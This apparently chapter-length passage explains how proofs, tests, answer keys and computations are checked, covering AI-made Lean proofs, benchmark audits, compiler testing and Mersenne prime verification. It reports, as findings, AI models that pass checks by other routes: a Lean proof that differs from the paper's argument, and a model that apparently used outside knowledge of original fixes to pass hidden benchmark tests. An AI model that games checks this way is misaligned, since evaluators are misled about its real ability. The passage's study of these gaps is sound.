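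Lean's developers have responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, 36 of which now take part in a public comparison. Breitner also wrote one, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof. The formal proof makes a programming mistake in con-leche less likely to matter, but users still rely on the definition of an "incorrect proof" and on the software that checked the formal proof.

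A proof can be checked this way without anybody understanding the argument. The mathematician Peter Scholze had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs, according to a remark quoted in a presentation by Lean (2026). A team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections, without fully understanding it. In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about 13 million lines of Lean. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code himself. He also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The theorem was already known to be true, and mathematicians want proofs partly for the ideas in them.

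### Navier–Stokes: a proof that differs from the paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether smooth solutions to them can break down, one of its seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that such solutions can "blow up" after a finite time. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company released a paper and a formalisation of the argument in Lean. Checking the formalisation in Lean would not by itself show that the argument in the paper is correct.

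Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show why that doesn't follow. They begin with the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

and a bad proof of it, which factors the left-hand side as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and declares both factors non-negative. The factorisation is wrong, as substituting x = 0 shows, since the original expression gives 1 and the factors give −1. The second step is wrong too, because x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. They asked an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, to write this argument as a Lean proof. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

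An AI system drafts a Lean proof using the written proof as a guide, submits it, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. If the written proof has a gap, Lean will reject a faithful translation of it but accept a proof that establishes the statement another way.

One of their two examples from OpenAI's proof concerns a function F on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. An operator N differentiates F in a fixed direction, and N⁻¹ undoes this. The paper and the Lean code both limit how large N⁻¹F can be:

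- paper: size of N⁻¹F up to m derivatives ≤ constant × size of F up to m + 4 derivatives
- Lean: size of N⁻¹F up to m derivatives ≤ constant × size of F up to m + 5 derivatives

The Lean version is weaker, because a mathematician can use it only with control over one more derivative of F. The difference comes from the proofs. The paper breaks F into waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of whole numbers. Control over m + 4 derivatives makes the wave at frequency k no larger than about |k|^−(m+4). Taking m derivatives of the output multiplies this by up to |k|^m, and undoing N multiplies it by up to about |k|. That leaves

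|k|^−(m+4) × |k|^m × |k| = |k|^−3

The number of frequencies at distance R from zero grows roughly in proportion to R, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/R², which is finite. The Lean proof uses a fourth power in the sum instead of a third, which requires one more derivative.

This mismatch shows that Lean checked a different lemma by a somewhat different argument. It is not a sign that the paper is wrong, because the exponents in the paper's version add up. The difference is larger in their other example, where the paper bounds a term involving pressure by a measure of the fluid's velocity alone, while the Lean bound also involves how sharply the velocity changes from place to place. The Lean proof uses another method, and neither bound obviously implies the other.

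Bastounis and colleagues do not say whether the paper is correct. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. On that account, the theorem is proved, but the paper needs refereeing like any other. A mathematician who cites the stronger lemma from the paper cannot cite the Lean code as proof of it.

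### Whether faithful translation is harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also claim that faithful translation is harder than the halting problem, which no procedure can solve. They imagine a textbook that takes a polynomial p(n, x₁, …, x_k) with whole-number coefficients. It defines N as the smallest n for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in whole numbers from 0 upwards, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

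The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if N does. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so there is no N. A Lean translation can still pass the proof checker, because a standard Lean function for the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. In that translation N is 0 and r is 1, so the theorem reduces to 4 = 1 + 2 + 1, even though the r in the textbook's remark doesn't exist.

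Deciding whether N exists means deciding whether there is some n for which every choice of the x's fails. Someone who could solve the halting problem could settle any single n by asking whether a search for a solution ever stops, but they would still have infinitely many values of n to check. For polynomials with at least nine x's, Bastounis and colleagues prove that no procedure can settle the question in every case, even one that can solve the halting problem. They also show that longer chains of "there is" and "for every" make the question harder without limit.

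The theorem is sound, but it applies to a translator that must, for every text in an infinite family, produce either a faithful translation or a correct verdict that none exists. Most translators don't have to do that. Someone can translate "The largest diamond in the drawer is blue" into French without checking whether the drawer contains any diamonds. Similarly, a translator into Lean could write "If N exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1", or report that it is unsure. The added condition arguably changes the text, since the textbook takes N for granted, but readers can see the condition, whereas the 0 in the other version is easy to miss. The result rules out a perfect detector of empty definitions but doesn't measure how often AI systems mistranslate ordinary mathematics.

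Some evidence on that question comes from a Meta project. In the spring of 2026, the company claimed to have translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote several members of the Lean community who looked at the results. Meta claimed in its paper that 56% of the target statements in one book had a formal version, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the statements proved in the algebraic geometry folder seemed to be exactly those already in Mathlib. These findings come from individual readers in an online discussion and cover only part of the collection, but they show that code can compile without being a faithful translation of the textbook.

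### Yang–Mills: whether the theorem is the one announced

Someone who cares only about the final theorem can tolerate a mismatch between the proof in a paper and the proof in Lean, but a mismatch in the theorem statement is more serious.

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. A solution to the Millennium Prize problem about it must show that the theory exists as exact mathematics, without approximations, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that the theory exists. The company gave the material to a committee of five physicists: Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

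In a statement on 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched standard usage in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one. A week later they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the Lean code ran to about a million lines, and that the committee said it did "not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

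On 25 November, the committee (Douglas and colleagues) wrote that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. The theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. People who knew the physics had to find this gap in the specification, because Comparator would have accepted a valid proof of the weak theorem if someone had supplied that theorem as the trusted statement.

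The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects that the result does not solve the existence half of the prize problem either. He cites the official description by Jaffe and Edward Witten, under which a proof of existence by "compactness" does not count unless other methods establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the axioms for a quantum field theory.

A compactness argument starts with a sequence of approximations, such as versions of a physical theory on finer and finer grids. It shows that they stay within bounds, which implies that some selection of them approaches a limit. For example, the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … stays within bounds, and its odd-numbered terms have the limit 1 while its even-numbered terms have the limit −1. The bounds guarantee that a limit exists but don't determine which one it is or what it is like. In a physical theory, the limit could in principle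 be a trivial one in which particles never interact.

Woit says that OpenAI's proof is of this kind and that nobody has separately established the mass gap or anything comparable. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a blog post published before the committee released the code, raises a related difficulty. The prize problem asks for a theory on all of space-time, not just in a finite volume, and it is unclear what it means for the infinite-volume limit to exist if nobody knows whether that limit has a mass gap.

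The committee did not address this objection in its statement of 25 November. It came closest to a reply when it reported that the submission had passed the stronger tests. If those tests establish enough about the limit, the exception in the official description might apply, but if they show only that the limit comes from the right equations, Woit's reading looks correct. Jaffe helped write the description and sat on the committee, which gives some weight to its judgement that the theory is Yang–Mills, but that judgement is narrower than a ruling on the prize. Mint went further, reporting that the model had cleared the first of the problem's two hurdles. Both sides can accept every line of the Lean proof, because they disagree about what "Yang–Mills theory exists" requires.

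### Answer keys are claims too

Many tests of mathematical ability ask only for a final answer, not a proof. A program compares the answer with an answer key, which is about as simple as checking can be. But each entry in the key is itself a claim that somebody had to work out.

MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of AI systems, has questions on 57 subjects, including several kinds of mathematics. Researchers who rechecked the questions found that some answers in the key were wrong. Each error matters more in a short test. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, the research organisation Epoch AI's set of very difficult problems for testing AI systems, had 50 problems at its launch in 2025, so one wrong answer in the key could change a score by two percentage points.

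If an answer key has an error, the checker will reject every correct answer to that problem and accept any answer that repeats the error. Suppose 10 of the 100 answers in a key are wrong. Somebody who solves every problem correctly will score 90, so somebody who scores 95 must have matched at least five of the wrong answers, either by making the same mistakes or by having seen the key. Errors like these are difficult to notice on very hard problems, because when a correct answer doesn't match the key, people will usually assume that the solver got it wrong.

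## Testing and proving programs

A program's test suite is much like an answer key, giving an expected output for each input. But the claim that a program passes its tests is the weakest of three that people make about programs, and each needs a different check.

### Three claims about one function

*Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small function as an example. The function takes a list of whole numbers in which one number appears once and all the others appear twice, and returns the one that appears once. A bookkeeper could use it to find the one payment without a matching receipt.

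The weakest claim is that the function passes certain tests. For example, it should return 9 for the list 4, 9, 4 and 2 for the list 7, 7, 2. Running the function checks this immediately, but an incorrect function that always returns the last number would also pass the second test.

A stronger claim is that the function meets its specification on every input. The specification consists of a precondition P, which describes the inputs it covers, and a postcondition Q, which describes the correct output. If C is the function, the claim is

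for every list x, if P(x) is true, then Q(x, C(x)) is true

A proof can establish this, but no number of tests can, because there are infinitely many lists. Li and colleagues write the function and its specification in Lean, which checks proofs about programs in the same way as proofs in mathematics. Rice's theorem rules out a tool that could settle every question of this kind, so somebody still has to find the proof. Li and colleagues trained an AI model to look for proofs, and it succeeded on 62.0% of 427 tasks. Its failures on the rest don't show that those programs are wrong.

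The bookkeeper cares about a third claim, that the function does what she needs. Suppose every payment has a receipt, so every number in her list appears twice. The function then returns 0. The proof is still valid, because the precondition excludes such lists, but the bookkeeper may look for the receipt for a £0 payment. To notice this problem, somebody has to know which lists she will use and how she will read the answer. Li and colleagues exclude from their project the step from informal wishes to a formal specification, which raises the same difficulty as finding a faithful formal statement of a theorem.

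### What a clean run of tests supports

Passing tests can still support a claim about inputs that nobody tried, if the tester chose the test inputs at random. Suppose a program fails on a share p of the inputs it will receive, and a tester draws n of those inputs independently. The program passes each test with probability 1 − p, so it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

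(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 300 tests without a failure, the bound is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. To support a claim of less than one failure per million uses, a manufacturer needs about three million failure-free tests.

The 95% describes the testing procedure. A program with a failure rate above the bound has less than a 5% chance of passing every test. That doesn't make it 95% likely that a program that passed is below the bound, because that probability also depends on how common programs above the bound were to begin with.

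The bound also assumes that the program does not change. If test 200 reveals a fault and a programmer fixes it, the first 199 results apply only to the old version. Running the same inputs again shows that the fix works on those inputs, but the tester needs new ones to restart the count.

The most important assumption is that users' inputs resemble the tests. Suppose 2% of their inputs are of a kind the tests never included. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound for the other 98% is still about 0.1%, but the program could fail on every input of the untested kind, so its overall failure rate could be about 2.1%. More tests of the old kind can never bring the overall bound below 2%. For example, the search program that miscalculates a midpoint when the ends of its range are in the billions would pass a million random tests on lists of a thousand entries. The bound is even less relevant when an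 attacker is looking for inputs that make the program fail.

### Random tests of C compilers

A compiler translates a program from a language people write in, such as C, into instructions for a processor. A mistake in the compiler can make a correct program give wrong answers, so relying on nearly any program written in C means trusting its compiler too.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports three years of testing 11 compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran each version and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. The researchers didn't need to know the right answer in advance, but the method would miss a mistake that all the compilers shared. Each program must also have only one correct output, which is difficult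 to arrange because the C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, for which it prescribes no result. One example is adding two numbers whose sum is too large for its type.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. In one case, a version of GCC compiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, and the compiled code returned true.

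The developers' own test suites had missed these bugs. Adding Csmith's programs to the GCC and LLVM suites barely increased the share of compiler code that the tests ran, yet the programs exposed new faults. A line of code can run in every test and still fail on a combination of features that no test contains.

The study also shows how much a failure rate depends on where the inputs come from. Across the versions the team tested on a million random programs, the crash rates of GCC and LLVM fell by a factor of at least a thousand. But Yang and colleagues point out that they could make the crash rate as high as they liked by having Csmith generate code that triggers known bugs. Csmith also did not generate strings, floating-point numbers or functions that call themselves, so even if the compilers had handled all million programs correctly, they could still have failed often on code with those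 features.

### A compiler with a proof

One of the 11 compilers, CompCert, came with a machine-checked proof for much of its code. Such a proof is meant to show that the compiler's output behaves as the original C program should. To state this exactly, the developers have to specify what C programs mean and what each processor instruction does.

Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code. All six were in the front end, which first processes the C source and was outside the proof. In one case, a program tested whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1, and the test came out false in the compiled code.

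Two further bugs came from a gap in the specification of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, but the instruction has room for only a 16-bit signed number, which cannot be that large. The specification omitted this limit, so the proof did not exclude the bad instruction. The assembler, the program that runs next, rejected it.

CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. In the middle stage, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster, the team found bugs in every other compiler but none in CompCert, even in earlier versions. Tests alone could not have shown that CompCert had no such bugs, because they covered only the kinds of program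 that Csmith generates. The proof covers every program in its scope, but tests were needed to find where that scope ended.

A proof about source code also depends on the compiler. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware), proved that its C code meets a specification. Yang and colleagues note that an incorrect C compiler can undermine such proofs, because the processor runs the compiled code rather than the C.

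### Bugs in verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, often to keep copies of the same data. It has to work even when messages go missing, arrive twice or reach a computer that has just restarted. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, simulated network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs:

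- 11 in the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and the disk
- 3 in the verification tools
- 2 in the specifications

Researchers spent more than eight months searching for bugs in systems with proofs, including in their protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. They found none in the protocols. Many of the known bugs they examined in mature systems without proofs were in the protocols.

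Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs could make a server crash or hang. In Verdi, the unverified code erased the old backup of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between would destroy both. Another crash happened in Verdi's verified code, which ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover memory use. Two of the bugs in the tools could cause a tool to report that an incorrect program had passed.

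One of the specification bugs concerned duplicate requests. If a customer's computer sends "Add £10" and receives no reply, it may send the request again, but the server should add the money only once. IronFleet's code handled this correctly, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this guarantee. Fonseca and colleagues still call it a bug, because applications generally expect the guarantee. Both sides agree on what the proof establishes, so the dispute is about what users need.

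Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, objected to the comparison with unverified systems. He wanted to know which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of resources. This is a fair objection to citing the study as evidence that proof is the best use of a budget. It is a weaker objection to the finding about where the bugs were, although that finding comes from a small sample of three prototypes and 16 bugs.

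### When the tests are wrong

A proof depends on its specification, just as a test result depends on the test. AI companies have learned this from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system receives the code and a description of the problem, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes meant to fix it. To pass, the patch must satisfy tests that the system cannot see. Some check that it solves the problem, and others that everything else still works.

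OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes an audit of 138 of these problems. The company chose the ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed in detail from the original one. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned.
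- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that were hard for its model, and flawed tests are one reason a model fails. But even if the other 362 problems had no flaws, about 82 of the 500, or 16.4%, would be flawed. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the set was flawed, partly because the projects' maintainers had accepted the original fix for every problem. Their acceptance is good evidence that the original fix works, but not that the tests will accept a different correct fix.

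Flawed tests also make high scores suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI, its developer, considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter, so the model seems to have had information that was not in the description.

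OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes its audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the full set. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the full set.

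Some of these tasks had the opposite fault, with tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the full set, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is narrower than "broken" because it excludes tasks with weak tests, which are easy to pass. Two people can rerun a test and get the same result, but whether the test is fair is a matter of judgement, and the reviewers disagreed about some tasks.

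The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It might have guessed the hidden requirements, remembered the original fixes or benefited from weak tests, and we can't tell these apart from the score alone.

### What maintainers would accept

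Even a sound test may leave out something that users need. In open-source software, maintainers decide whether to merge a patch, which means adding it to the official code. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares their decisions with test results ("PRs" are pull requests, the usual way to submit a patch). METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by AI systems. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI systems.

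The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model scored 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

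Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. These patches may work, but maintainers have to read and change the code for years afterwards. They rejected others for breaking something else or failing to solve the original problem. The tests were wrong to pass those patches, even judged only on whether the code works. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller comparison, also counted missing tests and documentation among the reasons a patch might not be ready to merge.

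METR found few mistakes in the other direction, where tests reject a good patch. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and would have accepted a patch for only one of them. Despite the apparent conflict, this can be consistent with OpenAI's audit, because a patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong. The sample was also small. Even if it was random, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 16%.

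METR's result shows that a test score of 60% does not mean 60% of the patches are ready to use. METR does not claim that AI systems cannot write patches that maintainers would accept. The systems had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

### Programmed checks and AI judges

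Asking people to review everything is slow, so developers often have an AI system judge the work instead. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with programmed checks on tasks an agent did in ordinary desktop software, such as editing a spreadsheet. The AI judge looked at screenshots and the record of the agent's actions. The programmed checks inspected the state of the software directly, for example by opening the saved file and reading a cell.

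On 113 of 120 tasks, the programmed checks agreed with human reviewers about whether the agent had succeeded. The AI judge agreed with the reviewers on 95. The gap was smaller for the individual requirements within each task, where the programmed checks agreed with reviewers 97.3% of the time and the AI judge 92.2%. A task counts as complete only if the agent meets every requirement, so one misjudged requirement can change the verdict on the whole task. If an agent types two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the screenshot may look right, but a program that reads the cells will find the mistake.

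The programmed checks needed correcting first. Wei and colleagues ran them on 450 simple practice tasks and compared the results with an AI judge's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the researchers traced 76 of these disagreements to errors in the checks. An automated procedure repaired 68 of the 76. On the 120 tasks that people had reviewed, the repairs raised the checks' agreement with the reviewers from 85.2% to 94.1%. The AI judge agreed with the reviewers 79.2% of the time, only about six percentage points less than the unrepaired checks.

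The comparison also favoured programmed checks because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that had at least one requirement a program could not reliably check. They used an AI judge for those tasks. In a drawing app, for instance, a programmed check can confirm that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow, but it may not be able to tell whether the arrow appears to connect the right boxes.

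## Re-running a computation

A test needs an expected answer, and for many calculations nobody has one. If a researcher reports that a computer model predicts a certain number of hospital admissions next winter, the simplest check is to repeat the calculation and see whether it gives the same number.

### Re-running, re-analysis and replication

*Re-running* means repeating a procedure on the same inputs. Suppose a researcher surveys 1,000 office workers and reports that those who cycle to work take 2.1 fewer sick days a year than those who drive. Running the same program on the same survey file again would be re-running the analysis. A *re-analysis* applies a new method to the same data, for example by comparing only workers of the same age. A *replication* investigates the same question with new data, here by surveying other workers. The names vary, and Western University of Health Sciences'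 *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* uses "reproducibility" for re-running, "robustness" for re-analysis and "replicability" for replication.

If a re-run gives 1.6 instead of 2.1, somebody has made a mistake or failed to record a step. A re-analysis could give 1.6 without any mistake, because reasonable researchers choose different methods. A replication could too, because another 1,000 workers will have different illnesses.

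If the re-run gives 2.1, the researcher probably didn't mistype the figure, and her computer probably didn't miscalculate it. She also didn't make the figure up, since the program produces it. But she could have made up the survey answers, and the program would turn them into 2.1 every time. The program would also repeat its own bugs, such as counting blank answers as zero sick days. Even with sound data and code, the figure doesn't show an employer whether cycling prevents illness, because healthy people may be more likely to cycle.

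### Getting the same digits

An exact match requires the same code and the same inputs, including the starting value, or "seed", for any random numbers. It also requires the same software environment, because a new version of a statistics library may handle missing values differently. The computer must do the arithmetic in the same order too, although the order of an addition makes no difference on paper.

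Order matters on a computer because it stores most numbers to a limited precision. The usual format, *double precision*, keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Near 10^16 it has room only for even whole numbers, so the computer rounds 10^16 + 1 back down to 10^16. As a result,

(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0

1 + (10^16 − 10^16) = 1

The second calculation is correct because the large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a less extreme example. It takes the numbers 1, 0.01, 0.00001 and 0.0000000001 and their negatives, which sum to exactly zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals, all within 10^−16 of zero.

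An error that small wouldn't matter in a study of sick days. A checker can accept any answer that is close enough, unless a later step turns a tiny difference into a large one.

### Why a language model can give 80 answers to one question

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token and then chooses one. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always chooses the token with the highest score, so the same question should produce the same answer.

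Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birth date of 11 May 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". These are compatible, since Queens is part of New York City, but each token depends on the ones before it, so the answers diverged from there.

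Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip (GPU), and the results were identical to the last digit. The company argues that differences between runs in this case don't come from the chip's many cores working at once, with the order of the additions depending on which core finishes first, although that is a common explanation.

It identified other people's questions as the cause. A server handles several requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the additions in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. When the server is busy, the batch is larger, so the computer adds the numbers for your question in a different order and gets slightly different scores. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen.

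The company then rewrote the relevant routines so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were the same. This made the server slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to handle 1,000 requests and the faster of two repeatable versions took 42 seconds, although the company had not put much effort into speeding up the repeatable versions.

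Repeatability can slow training much less than it slows a public server. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SDCs in the Wild* that making training runs repeatable at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, changed the time per step by no more than 0.01%. The two settings aren't directly comparable, because the people who run a training job decide what goes into each batch, while a public server has to take whatever requests arrive.

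When someone checks a claim about what an AI system wrote, a different answer on the second attempt is therefore weak evidence that somebody made up the first. Matching answers are also limited as evidence that their content is true. The 1,000 identical texts from the repaired software are no better evidence of where Feynman was born than one of them.

### The search for Mersenne primes

The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) is a volunteer project that has looked for primes of the form 2^P − 1 since 1996. Its computers first look for small factors. If they find none, they run a test that, like Lucas's, indicates whether the number is prime without finding its factors. Because the results come without a certificate like Cole's, the project has had to find other ways to check that its volunteers' computers were right.

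GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy* explains the classic method, the Lucas–Lehmer test. Start with 4. Square it, subtract 2, and keep the remainder after dividing by 2^P − 1. After P − 2 rounds, the remainder is 0 if 2^P − 1 is prime, and something else if it is not. For 2^7 − 1 = 127, the sequence is

4, 14, 67, 42, 111, 0

so 127 is prime. Now suppose a fault changes the 67 to 66. The sequence continues 36, 24, 66, and the test rejects a prime. Nothing about the final 66 looks wrong, since nearly every number the project tests ends with a remainder other than 0. A real test has tens of millions of rounds, and an error in any of them can spoil the result.

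For over twenty years the project checked for errors by running every test twice, usually about eight years apart. It compared the last 64 binary digits of the two results and, if they differed, ran the test again until two results matched. Historically, about 1.5% of runs were wrong when the software had reported no serious error, and about 50% were wrong when it had reported one.

If two runs each have a 1.5% chance of error and the errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about once in 4,400 cases. To go unnoticed, the two wrong results would also have to match in all 64 binary digits, a chance of about one in 18 billion billion. Comparing the results therefore catches almost all unrelated errors, but a bug in the software could produce the same wrong result twice.

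To guard against that, the project shifts the starting number's binary digits by a random amount in each run. Doubling a number and taking the remainder after division by 2^P − 1 moves its binary digits one place to the left, with the first digit moving to the end, so the software can undo the shift when it reads the answer. The two runs multiply different strings of digits, so a bug in the multiplication is very unlikely to affect both in the same way.

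### Catching errors during the run

A double check finds an error only after someone has run the computation twice, so the software also checks for errors as it runs. The true result of each squaring is a whole number, but the software uses floating-point arithmetic for speed and rounds to the nearest whole number each time. Rounding gives the wrong number if the accumulated error is more than 0.5, so the software checks, among other things, that the error stays below 0.4. Rounding also removes the small differences that come from adding in a different order, which is why two very different computers can agree on every digit.

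In August 2017, according to Prime-Wiki's *Gerbicz error checking*, Robert Gerbicz proposed a much stronger check. It works with a different test, which starts with 3 and squares it P times. If 2^P − 1 is prime, the final remainder is 9. A composite number could in principle pass, so this test only shows that a number is "probably prime". For 127, the first few numbers are 3, 9, 81 and 84, each being the square of the one before, with multiples of 127 removed. The check uses the fact that squaring a product gives the same result as multiplying the squares:

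1. Multiply the first three numbers, 3 × 9 × 81, which leaves a remainder of 28.
2. Square 28, which leaves 22.
3. Multiply the last three numbers, 9 × 81 × 84, which also leaves 22.

If a fault had turned the 84 into 85, the last step would have left 116. Here one extra squaring checks three squarings, and longer runs need proportionally fewer extra squarings. By multiplying together numbers taken 1,000 squarings apart, a program can check a million squarings with about 1,000 extra squarings and a similar number of multiplications.

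GIMPS estimates that runs with this check are more than 99.999% reliable. It still had to repeat them, because the check protects against hardware faults but not against forged results from volunteers. *On the Gerbicz error check*, by terezi, describes a version that raises the numbers to small random powers before multiplying them, so that a dishonest tester cannot make the errors cancel. The coin tosses in Freivalds's check of a matrix product provide the same defence.

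Since 2020, the project has had a way to avoid the second run, based on work by the cryptographer Krzysztof Pietrzak. Suppose a volunteer claims that squaring x a million times gives y. She also supplies m, the number she had at the halfway point. Her claim now has two parts, that half a million squarings lead from x to m and that another half a million lead from m to y. The checker combines them, using a number r that she could not choose, into a single claim:

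half a million squarings lead from x^r × m to m^r × y

If either part is false, the combined claim is almost certainly false too. The checker can halve the combined claim again, and after ten halvings only about 1,000 squarings remain, few enough to carry out directly. The volunteer's result now comes with a certificate, even though nobody has found a factor, and GIMPS says that checking the certificate takes less than 0.5% of the work of running the test again.

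### Confirming a record

On 11 October 2024, a test run on a GPU in Dublin indicated that 2^136,279,841 − 1, a number with 41,024,320 digits, was probably prime. The next day, a Lucas–Lehmer test on a different model of GPU in Texas confirmed that it was prime. GIMPS then had volunteers repeat the Lucas–Lehmer test with four programs, Prime95, PRPLL, Mlucas and CUDALucas, on Intel, AMD and NVIDIA hardware, and they finished on 19 October (GIMPS, 2024).

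Using different hardware is sensible because two processors of the same design can have the same flaw. Plus Magazine reports that the project's software exposed such a flaw in Intel's Skylake processors. The programs were not entirely separate, since George Woltman wrote Prime95 and contributed to the program PRPLL descends from. Mlucas, however, had a different author.

The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search discovered the prime 2^77,232,917 − 1 in December 2017. Confirming that it is prime took about a week, but checking that no smaller Mersenne prime had been missed took much longer. The project could officially call it the 50th Mersenne prime only in September 2025, after volunteers had double-checked every smaller candidate.

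### Processors that miscalculate

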